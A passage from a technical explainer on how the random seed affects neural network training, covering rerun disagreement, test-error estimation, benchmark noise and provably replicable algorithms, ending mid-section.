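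Exponential growth does occur under other conditions. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits, using the whole training set at every step to avoid randomness from batches. With an unusually large learning rate of 10, the distance between almost identical networks grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average λ was 0.68 per step, enough to multiply a difference by about 700 million in 30 steps. They saw no exponential growth at ordinary, small learning rates.

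The two findings may be compatible. A 30-step burst would be only about 0.1% of a 25,000-step run, so it would be easy to miss in a graph of the whole run. But the networks and learning rates were very different, and Kwok and colleagues leave open what drives the growth they observed.

### What makes training more or less sensitive

Most training procedures begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive by extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of the run. They also reduced sensitivity by increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images, and by replacing the 20-layer network with an 8-layer one that was twice as wide and had a similar number of weights. Because the replacement changed both width and depth, this test can't separate their effects.

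Two common techniques made training more sensitive: Adam, which adapts the size of the update for each weight, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Even the best combination, the wide network with a long warm-up, did not remove the barriers caused by a nudge at the very start of training.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a new task, is usually much less sensitive to tiny differences than training from random weights. This matters to developers who merge models by averaging their weights. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, averaged the weights of language models that they had pretrained separately, and the result scored close to chance on benchmarks. For models that had continued training from the same pretrained model, averaging weights worked slightly better than averaging predictions.

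More pretraining made fine-tuning less sensitive for the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues tested, but not on every task for the language model BERT. They fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and on two of the five tasks the longest-trained version had the highest barriers. Higher sensitivity did not mean worse performance on one of these two tasks, which was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The longest-trained version had the best accuracy on it after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 84% for the shortest-trained one.

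In some tests, longer pretraining also made OLMo, a language model with about a billion parameters, more sensitive when fine-tuned on maths problems. The researchers suggest that heavy training may fit a model too closely to its pretraining data, but they did not test this explanation.

### Why the sources don't add up

If each source of randomness made its own independent contribution to the result, their variances would add. The four sources in Summers and Dinneen's experiment would then have given a combined standard deviation of

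√(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.47 percentage points.

The measured figure was 0.26, hardly more than any one source produced alone.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 300 million parameters. They trained five models in each of three conditions, mostly on Google's TPU chips with bitwise reproducible arithmetic, so only the seeds could cause differences. The standard deviation of the loss on unseen text was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had contributed independently, the last figure would have been 0.0105. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so these results alone would not be conclusive.

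A toy example shows how each source can produce nearly all the variation by itself. Suppose the initial weights and the data order each have two possible seeds, 0 and 1, and the loss is high when the seeds match and low when they differ. Changing either seed switches the loss between high and low. Choosing both at random also gives high and low loss equally often. Varying either source alone therefore produces the full variance, so adding the two variances gives twice the actual total.

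The total variance has three parts: V₁ from the initial weights alone, V₂ from the data order alone, and V₁₂ from the particular combination of the two. Varying only the initial weights measures V₁ + V₁₂ on average, while varying only the data order measures V₂ + V₁₂. Taken at face value, Kim and colleagues' figures imply that V₁₂ is about 63% of the total.

The effects of different sources of randomness overlap less in some systems. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures, with fresh noise at every training step. They scored each model by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. Scores averaged about 35, with a standard deviation of 0.336 when only the training noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights varied,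 0.221 when only the data order varied, and 0.438 when all three varied. If the three contributions had been independent, the combined standard deviation would have been 0.50, only 14% more than the measured value.

Which source matters most also depends on the system and the measurement. The training noise mattered most in Dufour and colleagues' study, whereas the initial weights and data order had almost equal effects in Kim and colleagues'. For a language model with 124 million parameters, *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an average gap in training loss between runs, measured throughout training, of 0.0111 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0162 when only the data order did. Part of the larger gap may arise because the two runs train on different text at any given step, and some text is harder to predict.

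Training runs that end with similar losses can also have very different benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that, for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when only the initial weights changed.

Larger models and longer training did not eliminate the variation between seeds in image generators. Across four model sizes, Dufour and colleagues found that the standard deviation stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the average score throughout training. For the largest model, the luckiest of about 20 seeds needed half as many training steps as the unluckiest to reach the same score. A researcher who trained one model with each of two methods could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

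### Pretraining again from the same seed

Dufour and colleagues also trained 24 image generators with identical seeds, so the runs differed only in the rounding that varies when several GPUs work together. The finished weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of FID was 0.047, about 11% of the figure with different seeds. The equivalent share for accuracy was 85% in Summers and Dinneen's experiment and 74% in Morin and Willetts's.

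The reason for this contrast is unclear. Two unrelated sets of random weights of equal size would differ by about 141% of that size, so the image generators may not have diverged as far as the classifiers did. FID also summarises 50,000 generated images together, so differences between individual images can cancel out.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares billion-parameter language models pretrained from the same seed with models pretrained from different seeds. It found that refusals matched only slightly better between models that shared a seed.

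## How much reruns disagree, and what that says about test error

Recall the two spam filters that each mislabel 10% of emails but can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. If s is the share of emails that both filters mislabel, their disagreement rate is

0.10 + 0.10 − 2s.

If the filters' mistakes are statistically independent, s is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and the disagreement rate is 18%. Finding s requires comparing the filters' predictions, because it can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

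### How often retrained networks disagree

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, using an 18-layer image classifier trained on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They averaged the results over 100 models for each kind of rerun.

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
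| Training photographs only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Training the network on the same photographs in a different order changed its answer on 30% of test images. Training it on different photographs raised the figure only to about 35%, so changing the order alone produced almost as much disagreement as changing the data.

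The two networks shared many of their mistakes. If their errors had been independent, exactly one would have been right on about 45% of images (2 × 0.335 × 0.665). The rates are high partly because the training set was small, and more accurate networks have less room to disagree.

### How much of the spread in accuracy is luck

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) investigated whether training several times and keeping the highest-scoring run really gives a better model. Jordan trained a small image classifier on the full CIFAR-10 training set 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

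Jordan then divided the test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better models, runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

The seeds' luck came from individual images. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that mislabel image i. If a run's mistake on one image makes its mistakes on other images neither more nor less likely, the variance of its accuracy on n images is

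(1/n²) × the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) over all images.

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan also checked individual pairs of images. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

The measured variance is slightly larger than the predicted variance, and the gap between them gives an estimate of how much the runs vary in risk, which is their error on the whole distribution. The rounded figures give a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, and Jordan's own estimate is 0.033. Picking the run with the highest test accuracy would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

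Runs with nearly equal risk can still make different predictions, and we can use the same formula to calculate how much they differ. For image i, the chance that exactly one of two runs is right is 2eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). Adding this up over the test set gives 2 × 10,000² × 0.00145², or about 420 images. Each run mislabels about 558 images, and any other run also mislabels roughly 348 of them. Two runs whose accuracies differ by a fifth of a percentage point thus typically differ in correctness on about 4.2% of the test set.

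#### When some seeds really are better

The conclusion about luck depends on training long enough. When Jordan trained for 4 epochs instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation in risk was 0.52 points, so some of those networks were substantially better than others.

Fine-tuning can also produce real differences between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation in risk was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. Researchers had already recommended fine-tuning BERT many times and keeping the model that did best on validation data. Jordan's results support this for the larger version, but for the smaller one it would mostly select runs that scored well by chance.

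### Models that match on the test set but differ elsewhere

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, but a deployed model may face data from other cameras, hospitals or groups of people. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers can't use the test score to choose between these models, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one they get.

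They distinguish this from a more familiar cause of failure, in which the wrong pattern improves predictions on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any model that made the best possible predictions on those images would have used them. Retraining with a new seed should reproduce that fault.

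With underspecification, by contrast, the data allow for both a sound model and a flawed one, and identically trained models can fail in different ways. To detect it, D'Amour and colleagues applied stress tests to several models that differed only in choices that leave ordinary test performance unchanged. A stress test may compare accuracy between groups, such as people with different skin types, use data from another source, or check whether a harmless change to an input alters the prediction. They found that models varied on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

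Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy varied on several kinds of image, after removing the noise caused by the test sets' limited size. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the standard test images and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. Among 50 such classifiers, Jordan would expect to find two whose accuracy on the drawings differs by more than a percentage point.

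A one-point difference in accuracy on drawings is small when averaged over every kind of object, though differences could be larger within particular groups. Jordan could not explain why variation increased on unfamiliar images. For a hospital that retrains a model, passing a stress test once is not enough, because the new model may fail it even with the same test accuracy as the old one.

### Pretraining seeds and benchmark scores

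Pretraining a language model costs so much that researchers often compare two methods with one run of each. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier, *Physics of Language Models* reports that changing the seed moved accuracy by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the final word of a passage), 3 points on BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions) and 9 points on FDA (retrieving information from a document). The paper warns that an apparent gain of 2 points at this scale is often due to the seed.

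The limited size of the test can't fully explain the swings on LAMBADA, which has about 5,000 passages. If a model's mistakes on different passages were independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be at most 0.5/√5,000, or 0.7 percentage points, even if it had only a 50% chance of getting each passage right. A 4-point swing is nearly six times that. So, unlike Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, some of these models were probably better at the task than others.

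#### An improvement whose sign changes with the seed

Research on pre-pretraining shows how variation between reruns can affect a published result. In this technique, developers train a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as matching brackets, before training it on ordinary text. In 2025, Hu and co-authors reported, based on a single run, that a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less text to reach the same performance.

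In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) retested pre-pretraining in six languages, with three seeds for each setup. They tested their smallest models in 48 setups, which combined different languages, artificial sequences and tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). Pre-pretraining helped with all three seeds in 20 setups and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped or hurt depended on the seed.

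If pre-pretraining had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, about 6 setups would show three gains, 6 would show three losses and 36 would give mixed results. The 20 consistent gains therefore suggest that the technique has some benefit, although setups in the same language share baseline models and so aren't independent. Seven of the 20 came from the 8 English setups. In the other five languages, more than half of the setups gave mixed results, so a team with a single run could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

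These models were small and trained on only about 655 million tokens. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on at least 21 billion tokens. They had the resources to repeat only one comparison with three seeds, for a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the change in score from pre-pretraining, in percentage points.

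| Benchmark | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | +3.1 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| BLiMP (recognising grammatical sentences) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA are large compared with the differences between seeds. On RACE and BLiMP, one run could have supported either conclusion.

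The repeats also weaken part of the paper's explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gains to a better ability to retrieve words from much earlier in the text. In their test of this ability, pre-pretraining improved the loss with two seeds but slightly worsened it with the third. HellaSwag and LAMBADA scores still rose by more than 3 points with that seed.

A precaution that takes less compute than repeating runs is to average scores from several checkpoints late in training instead of relying on the final model. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches across 12 combinations of model size and training data. The estimated effect on BLiMP changed sign between the approaches in half of the combinations, but the effect on the average of ten other benchmarks never did. In one case, the estimated effect on grammar was a gain of 2.9 points using the final models but a loss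 of 0.3 points when averaged over six checkpoints. Averaging reduces fluctuations within a run, but it can't replace repeated runs because all the checkpoints come from one seed.

### Estimating test error without labels

In the table of CIFAR-10 results above, the disagreement rate is close to the test error in every row. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed this in 2020 for pairs of models trained on separate samples. Jiang and colleagues later found that it also roughly holds for two runs on the same data, which is much more useful because it doesn't require a second training sample. A hospital could train its classifier twice, count how often the two models disagree on new scans, and estimate the models' error before doctors label the scans.

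When Jiang and colleagues varied the width, depth and batch size of networks on three image datasets, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate for two runs on the same data. Even with only 2,000 training images, when the error was very high, the two stayed within about 30% of each other. The definition of disagreement doesn't guarantee that it will be close to the test error.

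#### Why the two rates can be equal

The case with two labels, 0 and 1, shows how the equality can arise. Take all the inputs for which a fraction p of runs predict 1. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if one predicts 1 and the other predicts 0, which has probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

Now suppose the correct label is 1 for the same fraction p of these inputs. A randomly chosen run is wrong if the label is 1 and it predicts 0, or the label is 0 and it predicts 1. The probability of an error is therefore also

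p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

For example, if 80% of runs call each of certain emails spam, and 80% of those emails really are spam, then two runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them on average, and a single run is wrong on 32% on average. If the share of runs predicting spam matches the true share of spam at every level, not just at 80%, the disagreement rate and the test error are also equal on average over all inputs.

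The assumption about the labels is a form of **calibration** in which the share of runs that predict a label equals how often that label is correct. It applies to the whole collection of runs, not to the confidence of any one model. The equality between disagreement and test error also concerns averages over many runs. In practice one pair is often enough because the disagreement rate varies little from pair to pair, but this small variation does not follow from the proof.

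Calibration fails when every run makes the same mistake. If all runs call a group of emails spam and a tenth of those emails are legitimate, the error on that group is 10% and the disagreement is zero. A bitwise reproducible procedure with a fixed seed is an extreme case, because two runs on the same data never disagree, however inaccurate the model is. Linear models trained on the same data rarely disagree even with different seeds.

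When calibration holds only approximately, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between average error and average disagreement is at most the **calibration error**. This is the sum, over every share q, of the absolute difference between q and the actual frequency of correct labels, weighted by how often each share occurs. In their experiment, networks with different initial weights had a gap of 3.0 points and a calibration error of 9.8 points. When the training photographs differed as well, the gap was 1.2 points and the calibration error was 4.4 points. The calibration error was smaller when the gap was smaller, but it was more than three times the gap in both cases.

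#### A prediction about benchmark noise

Jordan used the same premise to predict how much test accuracy varies between seeds. With two labels, each input contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, which is half its expected disagreement. If disagreement equals error on average and the seeds have nearly equal risk, the variance of accuracy on n test examples is about

error / (2n).

For a classifier with 10% error and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation of test error across reruns on the same test set is √(0.10 / 20,000), or 0.22 percentage points. The ordinary binomial formula gives 0.30, but it describes how much one model's error varies across random test sets.

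Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks in how much reruns varied. This is good evidence that the premise holds for images from the same source as the training data.

#### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that calibration explains less than it seems to, because Jiang and colleagues define it so strongly that the equality between disagreement and test error follows almost immediately. The disagreement rate is the error that the collection of runs would have if its own predictions gave the true frequencies of the labels, so assuming this kind of calibration is close to assuming that disagreement matches the real error.

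They also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They suggest that one may be able to assume calibration when the new data come from the same source as the training data. That assumption is much harder to defend when the source changes.

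To test it, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 large image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. On both, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The bound is therefore weakest where disagreement is highest, which is also where a warning would be most useful.

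Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as the calibration error grew, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The criticism therefore counts more against the proposed explanation than against the observed pattern, which is still not fully explained.

#### When the estimate fails

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image from PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of subject, and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to test error in most cases, but not when the networks moved from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. A user without labels could not have known which cases would be the exceptions.

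Garg and co-authors instead estimated error by setting a confidence threshold with labelled examples from the training source, then counting how many new inputs fell below it. Kirsch and Gal report that this method predicted error better than disagreement did, but that it also got worse as the new data became less like the training data.

Whether or not two models are calibrated, their average error is at least half their disagreement rate, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. If two runs disagree on 30% of this month's scans, their average error across all of this month's scans is at least 15%. High disagreement is therefore a reliable sign of high error, but low disagreement is reassuring only if the models don't share their mistakes.

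### Ways to reduce disagreement

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, so that one model's arbitrary mistakes matter less. If 70% of runs classify an email as spam, two single runs disagree about it 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. With a majority vote of five runs, the result is spam about 84% of the time, and two such votes disagree 27% of the time. With 25 runs in each vote, they disagree about 3% of the time. But if single runs are evenly split on an email, two votes still disagree half the time, however many runs each vote includes.

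Ensembles can also improve accuracy, especially when their members vary a lot. Jordan compared networks trained without augmentation to networks trained on a fifth of the data. Both kinds averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but accuracy varied 3.5 times as much between the runs without augmentation. A large ensemble of the networks trained without augmentation reached 91.2%, compared with 89.8% for an ensemble of the networks trained on a fifth of the data.

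The main drawback of averaging models is the extra computation, because every model has to be trained and then run on every input. Kim and colleagues trained language models on 200 million tokens and found that averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than they projected for a single model of unlimited size.

They then reduced the compute needed to run the ensemble by distillation, which trains a new model to imitate existing ones. A single 300-million-parameter model that imitated an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. It took about an eighth as much compute to run, although the developers still had to train the eight models first. The experiment measured loss, so it does not show how much less two such distilled models would disagree.

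Distillation can also keep a new model close to the one it replaces, by training it to match the old model's predictions as well as the correct labels. Companies care about this because an update can introduce new mistakes even when it improves accuracy. Suppose an old spam filter has 10% error and its replacement has 8%. If their mistakes are independent, the new filter corrects the old one's mistakes on 9.2% of emails and makes new mistakes on 7.2%, a churn of 16.4%. The smallest possible churn is 2%, which happens when the new filter makes no new mistakes.

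Imitating the old model more closely should bring churn nearer to that minimum, but it can also preserve mistakes that the new model would have corrected. Reducing churn and correcting mistakes don't always conflict. Kim and colleagues found that a language model trained to imitate another of the same size and design had a lower loss than its teacher. They wanted to make better use of limited data, so they did not measure churn.

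Fixing the seeds takes less compute than either method, but every source of randomness has to be fixed, including any noise added for privacy. It also does little to reduce disagreement when the training data change. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on different photographs disagreed about as often with shared initial weights as with different ones.

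## Getting the same answer from a fresh sample

Fixing the seed is much more useful in an algorithm that uses its randomness to keep small differences between samples from changing the output. Two teams could then collect separate data from the same source, run the same code with the same seed, and usually get exactly the same output.

### The definition

Impagliazzo and colleagues call an algorithm A **ρ-replicable** if, for every distribution D,

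Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from D, and r is a random string that both runs share. The probability is over S₁, S₂ and r. With ρ = 0.05, two runs return different outputs at most 5% of the time.

The outputs must be equal, so two spam filters that disagree on one email in a million count as different. The guarantee also covers every source of data, including sources for which two answers are almost equally good. But both samples must come from the same source, so the guarantee doesn't cover a fraud detector that a bank retrains after its customers' habits have changed.

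An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is perfectly replicable but useless. The difficulty is in making an algorithm both replicable and accurate.

Impagliazzo and colleagues also give a version with two parameters. A string r is η-good if at least a fraction 1 − η of samples lead to the same output, called the **canonical output** for r. This output can depend on r and D, but not on the particular sample. An algorithm is (η, ν)-replicable if a random string is η-good with probability at least 1 − ν.

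Each version implies the other, with some loss in the parameters. Two runs of an (η, ν)-replicable algorithm can differ only if the string isn't η-good or at least one run misses the canonical output, so ρ is at most 2η + ν. Conversely, two runs on a string that isn't η-good differ with probability at least η, so a ρ-replicable algorithm is (ρ/ν, ν)-replicable for any ν between ρ and 1. For example, if ρ = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, at least 90% of strings have a canonical output that at least 90% of samples lead to. Converting those two figures back guarantees only ρ ≤ 0.3.

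Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021), in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, independently defined almost the same property and called it pseudo-global stability. Their definition uses the two-parameter form and also requires the canonical output to be accurate. They wanted many users, each with a separate set of examples, to produce the same model so that a private vote could select it.

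Because the canonical output doesn't depend on the sample, replicability implies that a model's error on its training data is probably close to its error on new data. Replicability also lets outsiders check a result. Bun and colleagues point out that if a team publishes its algorithm and its string r, another team can repeat the analysis on a fresh dataset and expect the same conclusion.

That check is sound only if the first team drew r at random before seeing any results. Different strings can have different canonical outputs, so a team could try many strings and publish the one with the most convenient answer, which everyone who used that string would then confirm.

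### Why both runs need the same random string

Suppose an algorithm sees m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p and has to answer "mostly heads" or "mostly tails". It should almost always be right if p is at least 0.6 or at most 0.4. Between those values, either answer is acceptable.

The probability that the algorithm answers "mostly heads" is a polynomial in p, so it changes continuously. It is close to 0 at p = 0.4 and close to 1 at p = 0.6, so it equals exactly 1/2 for some coin in between. Two runs that share no randomness disagree about that coin half the time. More tosses make the probability rise more steeply, but it still equals 1/2 for some coin.

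Suppose both runs share a random string r, which sets a cut-off chosen uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. Each run answers "mostly heads" if its share of heads is above the cut-off. For each string, there is still a coin on which the runs differ half the time, but that coin varies with the string. If both runs measure a share of heads within 0.005 of p, their measurements are at most 0.01 apart. They give different answers only if the cut-off falls between those measurements, which happens with probability at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%, whatever p is.

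The same obstacle applies well beyond coins, and *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) gives an intuitive reason. One can turn any sample into any other by replacing one example at a time. If a deterministic algorithm never changed its output along the way, it would return the same output for every sample. An algorithm that learns anything from its data must therefore change its output somewhere, and some source of data will produce samples on both sides of the change.

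*Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) uses a topological version of this argument to derive limits for many learning tasks. Without shared randomness, no algorithm for a non-trivial task can guarantee a match more than half the time, and the limit is often much lower. For example, if the class contains every possible labelling of d points and the required error is small enough, no such algorithm can guarantee a match with probability above 1/d. For 100 points that is 1%, whereas a learner with shared randomness can reach 99%.

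The shared string can be short. Let g be the highest match probability that can be guaranteed without shared randomness. Hopkins and Moran prove that reaching a match probability of 1 − ρ takes at most log₂(1/g) + log₂(1/ρ) random bits, rounded up. For the 100 points and ρ = 0.01, that is 14 bits. The result does not limit the number of examples, which may have to be very large.

Keeping some of the randomness private has no advantage either. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that two runs are at least as likely to match when they share their whole random string as when they share only part of it.

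### Rounding to a shifted grid

The basic method for making a numerical answer replicable is to round it to a coarse grid in a random position. Suppose a bank wants to know what share of its transactions are fraudulent, and two teams estimate it from separate samples. Each team follows the same steps:

1. Use the shared string to choose an offset uniformly between 0 and 0.08.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.08, starting at the offset.
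3. Calculate the share of fraudulent transactions in the sample.
4. Return the midpoint of the cell that contains this share.

Suppose the two samples give estimates of 0.298 and 0.303. If the offset is 0.03, both estimates are in the cell from 0.27 to 0.35, and both teams return 0.31. If the offset is 0.06, there is a boundary at 0.30, so one team returns 0.26 and the other 0.34. The teams disagree only when the offset puts a boundary between their estimates, which happens for 0.005/0.08, or about 6%, of all offsets.

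If each estimate is within 0.004 of the truth, the two estimates are at most 0.008 apart, so a grid line falls between them with probability at most 0.008/0.08 = 0.1. Moving an estimate to the midpoint of its cell adds at most 0.04 to its error, so the final error is at most 0.044.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows how much data this takes. An estimate is within t of the truth, with failure probability δ, if the number of independent examples is at least

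n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

With t = 0.004 and δ = 0.01, n is about 166,000. A team that wanted only an ordinary estimate within 0.05 would need a sample of about 1,060. The two teams get different answers at most 12% of the time, including the 1% chance for each team that its estimate is off by more than t.

If the cells are made slightly wider, to use all of the permitted 0.05 error, the formula in Impagliazzo and colleagues' proof gives about 128,000 examples for the same 12%. This is still 121 times the ordinary requirement.

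Most of the extra data is needed to make a match more likely. Halving the chance that the grid separates the estimates, from 0.1 to 0.05, requires estimates twice as precise and therefore four times as much data, or about 662,000 examples. The number of examples needed grows as 1/ρ².

#### Chaining several estimates

The same method makes a much larger family of algorithms replicable. A **statistical query** is a request for the average of some function over the distribution, such as the share of spam emails that contain a certain word. Many learning algorithms can work with only approximate answers to such queries. If each answer comes from a shifted grid and matches in both runs, both runs make the same next query each time and finish with the same output.

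However, the chances of a mismatch add up across queries. If an algorithm makes ten queries, each one's failure probability can be only about a tenth of the total permitted, which multiplies the data needed per query by about 100.

This matters even more for algorithms that make decisions continually. In a **bandit problem**, a learner repeatedly chooses between actions, such as which advertisement to show, and sees a reward only for the action it chose. A replicable bandit algorithm has to make the same sequence of choices in two runs even though the rewards differ between runs.

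The algorithm in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of estimates small by repeating its chosen action until it has doubled the number of times it has tried that action. It then calculates new estimates on the shifted grid and chooses again. With ten actions and a million rounds, it does this fewer than 200 times. The total reward lost through poor choices grows with the number of rounds at the same rate as for the best non-replicable algorithms, but a smaller ρ increases the loss.

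### Why the 1/ρ² cost is unavoidable

Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the extra data, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Their proof uses the coin example, where the task is to tell whether p ≤ 1/2 − τ or p ≥ 1/2 + τ. An ordinary algorithm needs on the order of 1/τ² tosses, while a ρ-replicable one needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²), for any ρ below 1/16.

1. Fix one string for which the algorithm is accurate at both ends of the range and also consistent on average over the coins in between. At most a quarter of strings fail each of these three conditions, so at least one string meets them all.
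2. As p increases from 1/2 − τ to 1/2 + τ, the probability of answering "mostly heads" rises from below 1/4 to above 3/4. It can't rise too suddenly, because the share of heads in m tosses fluctuates by about 1/√m. Two coins whose biases differ by much less than that produce almost indistinguishable data.
3. So there is a range of biases, with a width of at least some constant times 1/√m, in which the probability of "mostly heads" is between 1/3 and 2/3. For any coin in this range, two runs differ with probability at least 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
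4. This range makes up a share of at least about 1/(τ√m) of all the biases between the two ends. The average probability of a mismatch is therefore also at least about 1/(τ√m). Since it can't be much more than ρ, m must be at least about 1/(τ²ρ²).

The random cut-off spreads the disagreement over many coins, but it can't make the uncertain range narrower than the noise in the data.

Reproducibility requires extra samples only because of coins for which either answer is acceptable. If every coin had a bias of exactly 0.4 or 0.6, an ordinary algorithm that was right 99% of the time would give the same answer on two independent samples at least 98% of the time, without any rounding. But the definition requires consistency for every distribution, including borderline cases, which can't be ruled out in advance.

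### Finding frequent items

A random cut-off also works for lists. Suppose a shop wants to list the products that each account for at least 5% of its sales. A product whose true share is exactly 5% would make the list in about half of all samples. Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this by allowing some flexibility in the threshold, say from 4% to 6%:

1. Draw a small sample of sales, and treat every product in it as a candidate.
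2. Draw a larger, fresh sample and estimate each candidate's share of sales.
3. Use the shared string to choose a cut-off between 4% and 6%, and remove every candidate below it.

The candidates will usually differ between two runs, but only in rare products that the last step removes. If a product's share is 5.02% in one run and 4.97% in the other, the cut-off falls between the two values with probability 0.05/2, or 2.5%.

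The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many products the shop sells, but it can still be enormous. For ρ = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give 183 sales for the first step and about 16 trillion for the second. The second figure is much larger than necessary, because the proof allows for all 183 candidates being near the cut-off, while at most 25 products can each have a 4% share. Still, a theorem that a replicable algorithm exists, even one that is efficient in the theoretical sense, doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is practical to run.

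#### Medians

The list of frequent items also helps with problems where a grid fails, such as finding an approximate median, a value with between 40% and 60% of the data below it. All the data might lie inside a single grid cell, and the cell's midpoint could be above all of it or below all of it. One can't choose a suitable cell width without knowing the scale of the data.

Impagliazzo and colleagues instead write the numbers in binary and match their leading digits. The algorithm first calculates the ordinary medians of many separate subsamples. It then finds the number of leading digits on which two of these medians agree about half the time, and searches for frequent sequences of that length or one digit longer. It picks one and fills in the remaining digits with either all zeros or all ones.

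Finding the number of digits is itself a median problem, so the algorithm calls itself on a far smaller range of possible answers. A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values but only about 64 possible lengths, and the recursion is just five levels deep. At the accuracy in this example, though, each level multiplies the bound on the amount of data by at least 300.

A replicable method for computing medians can make other algorithms replicable. If the acceptable answers to a problem form an interval, and an ordinary algorithm returns an acceptable answer more than half the time, the median of its answers over many samples is acceptable.

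### Increasing the probability of a match

An algorithm that matches itself only some of the time can serve as raw material for a better one. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that if two runs match more than three-quarters of the time, another algorithm can raise the probability as close to 1 as desired. It works by looking for canonical outputs:

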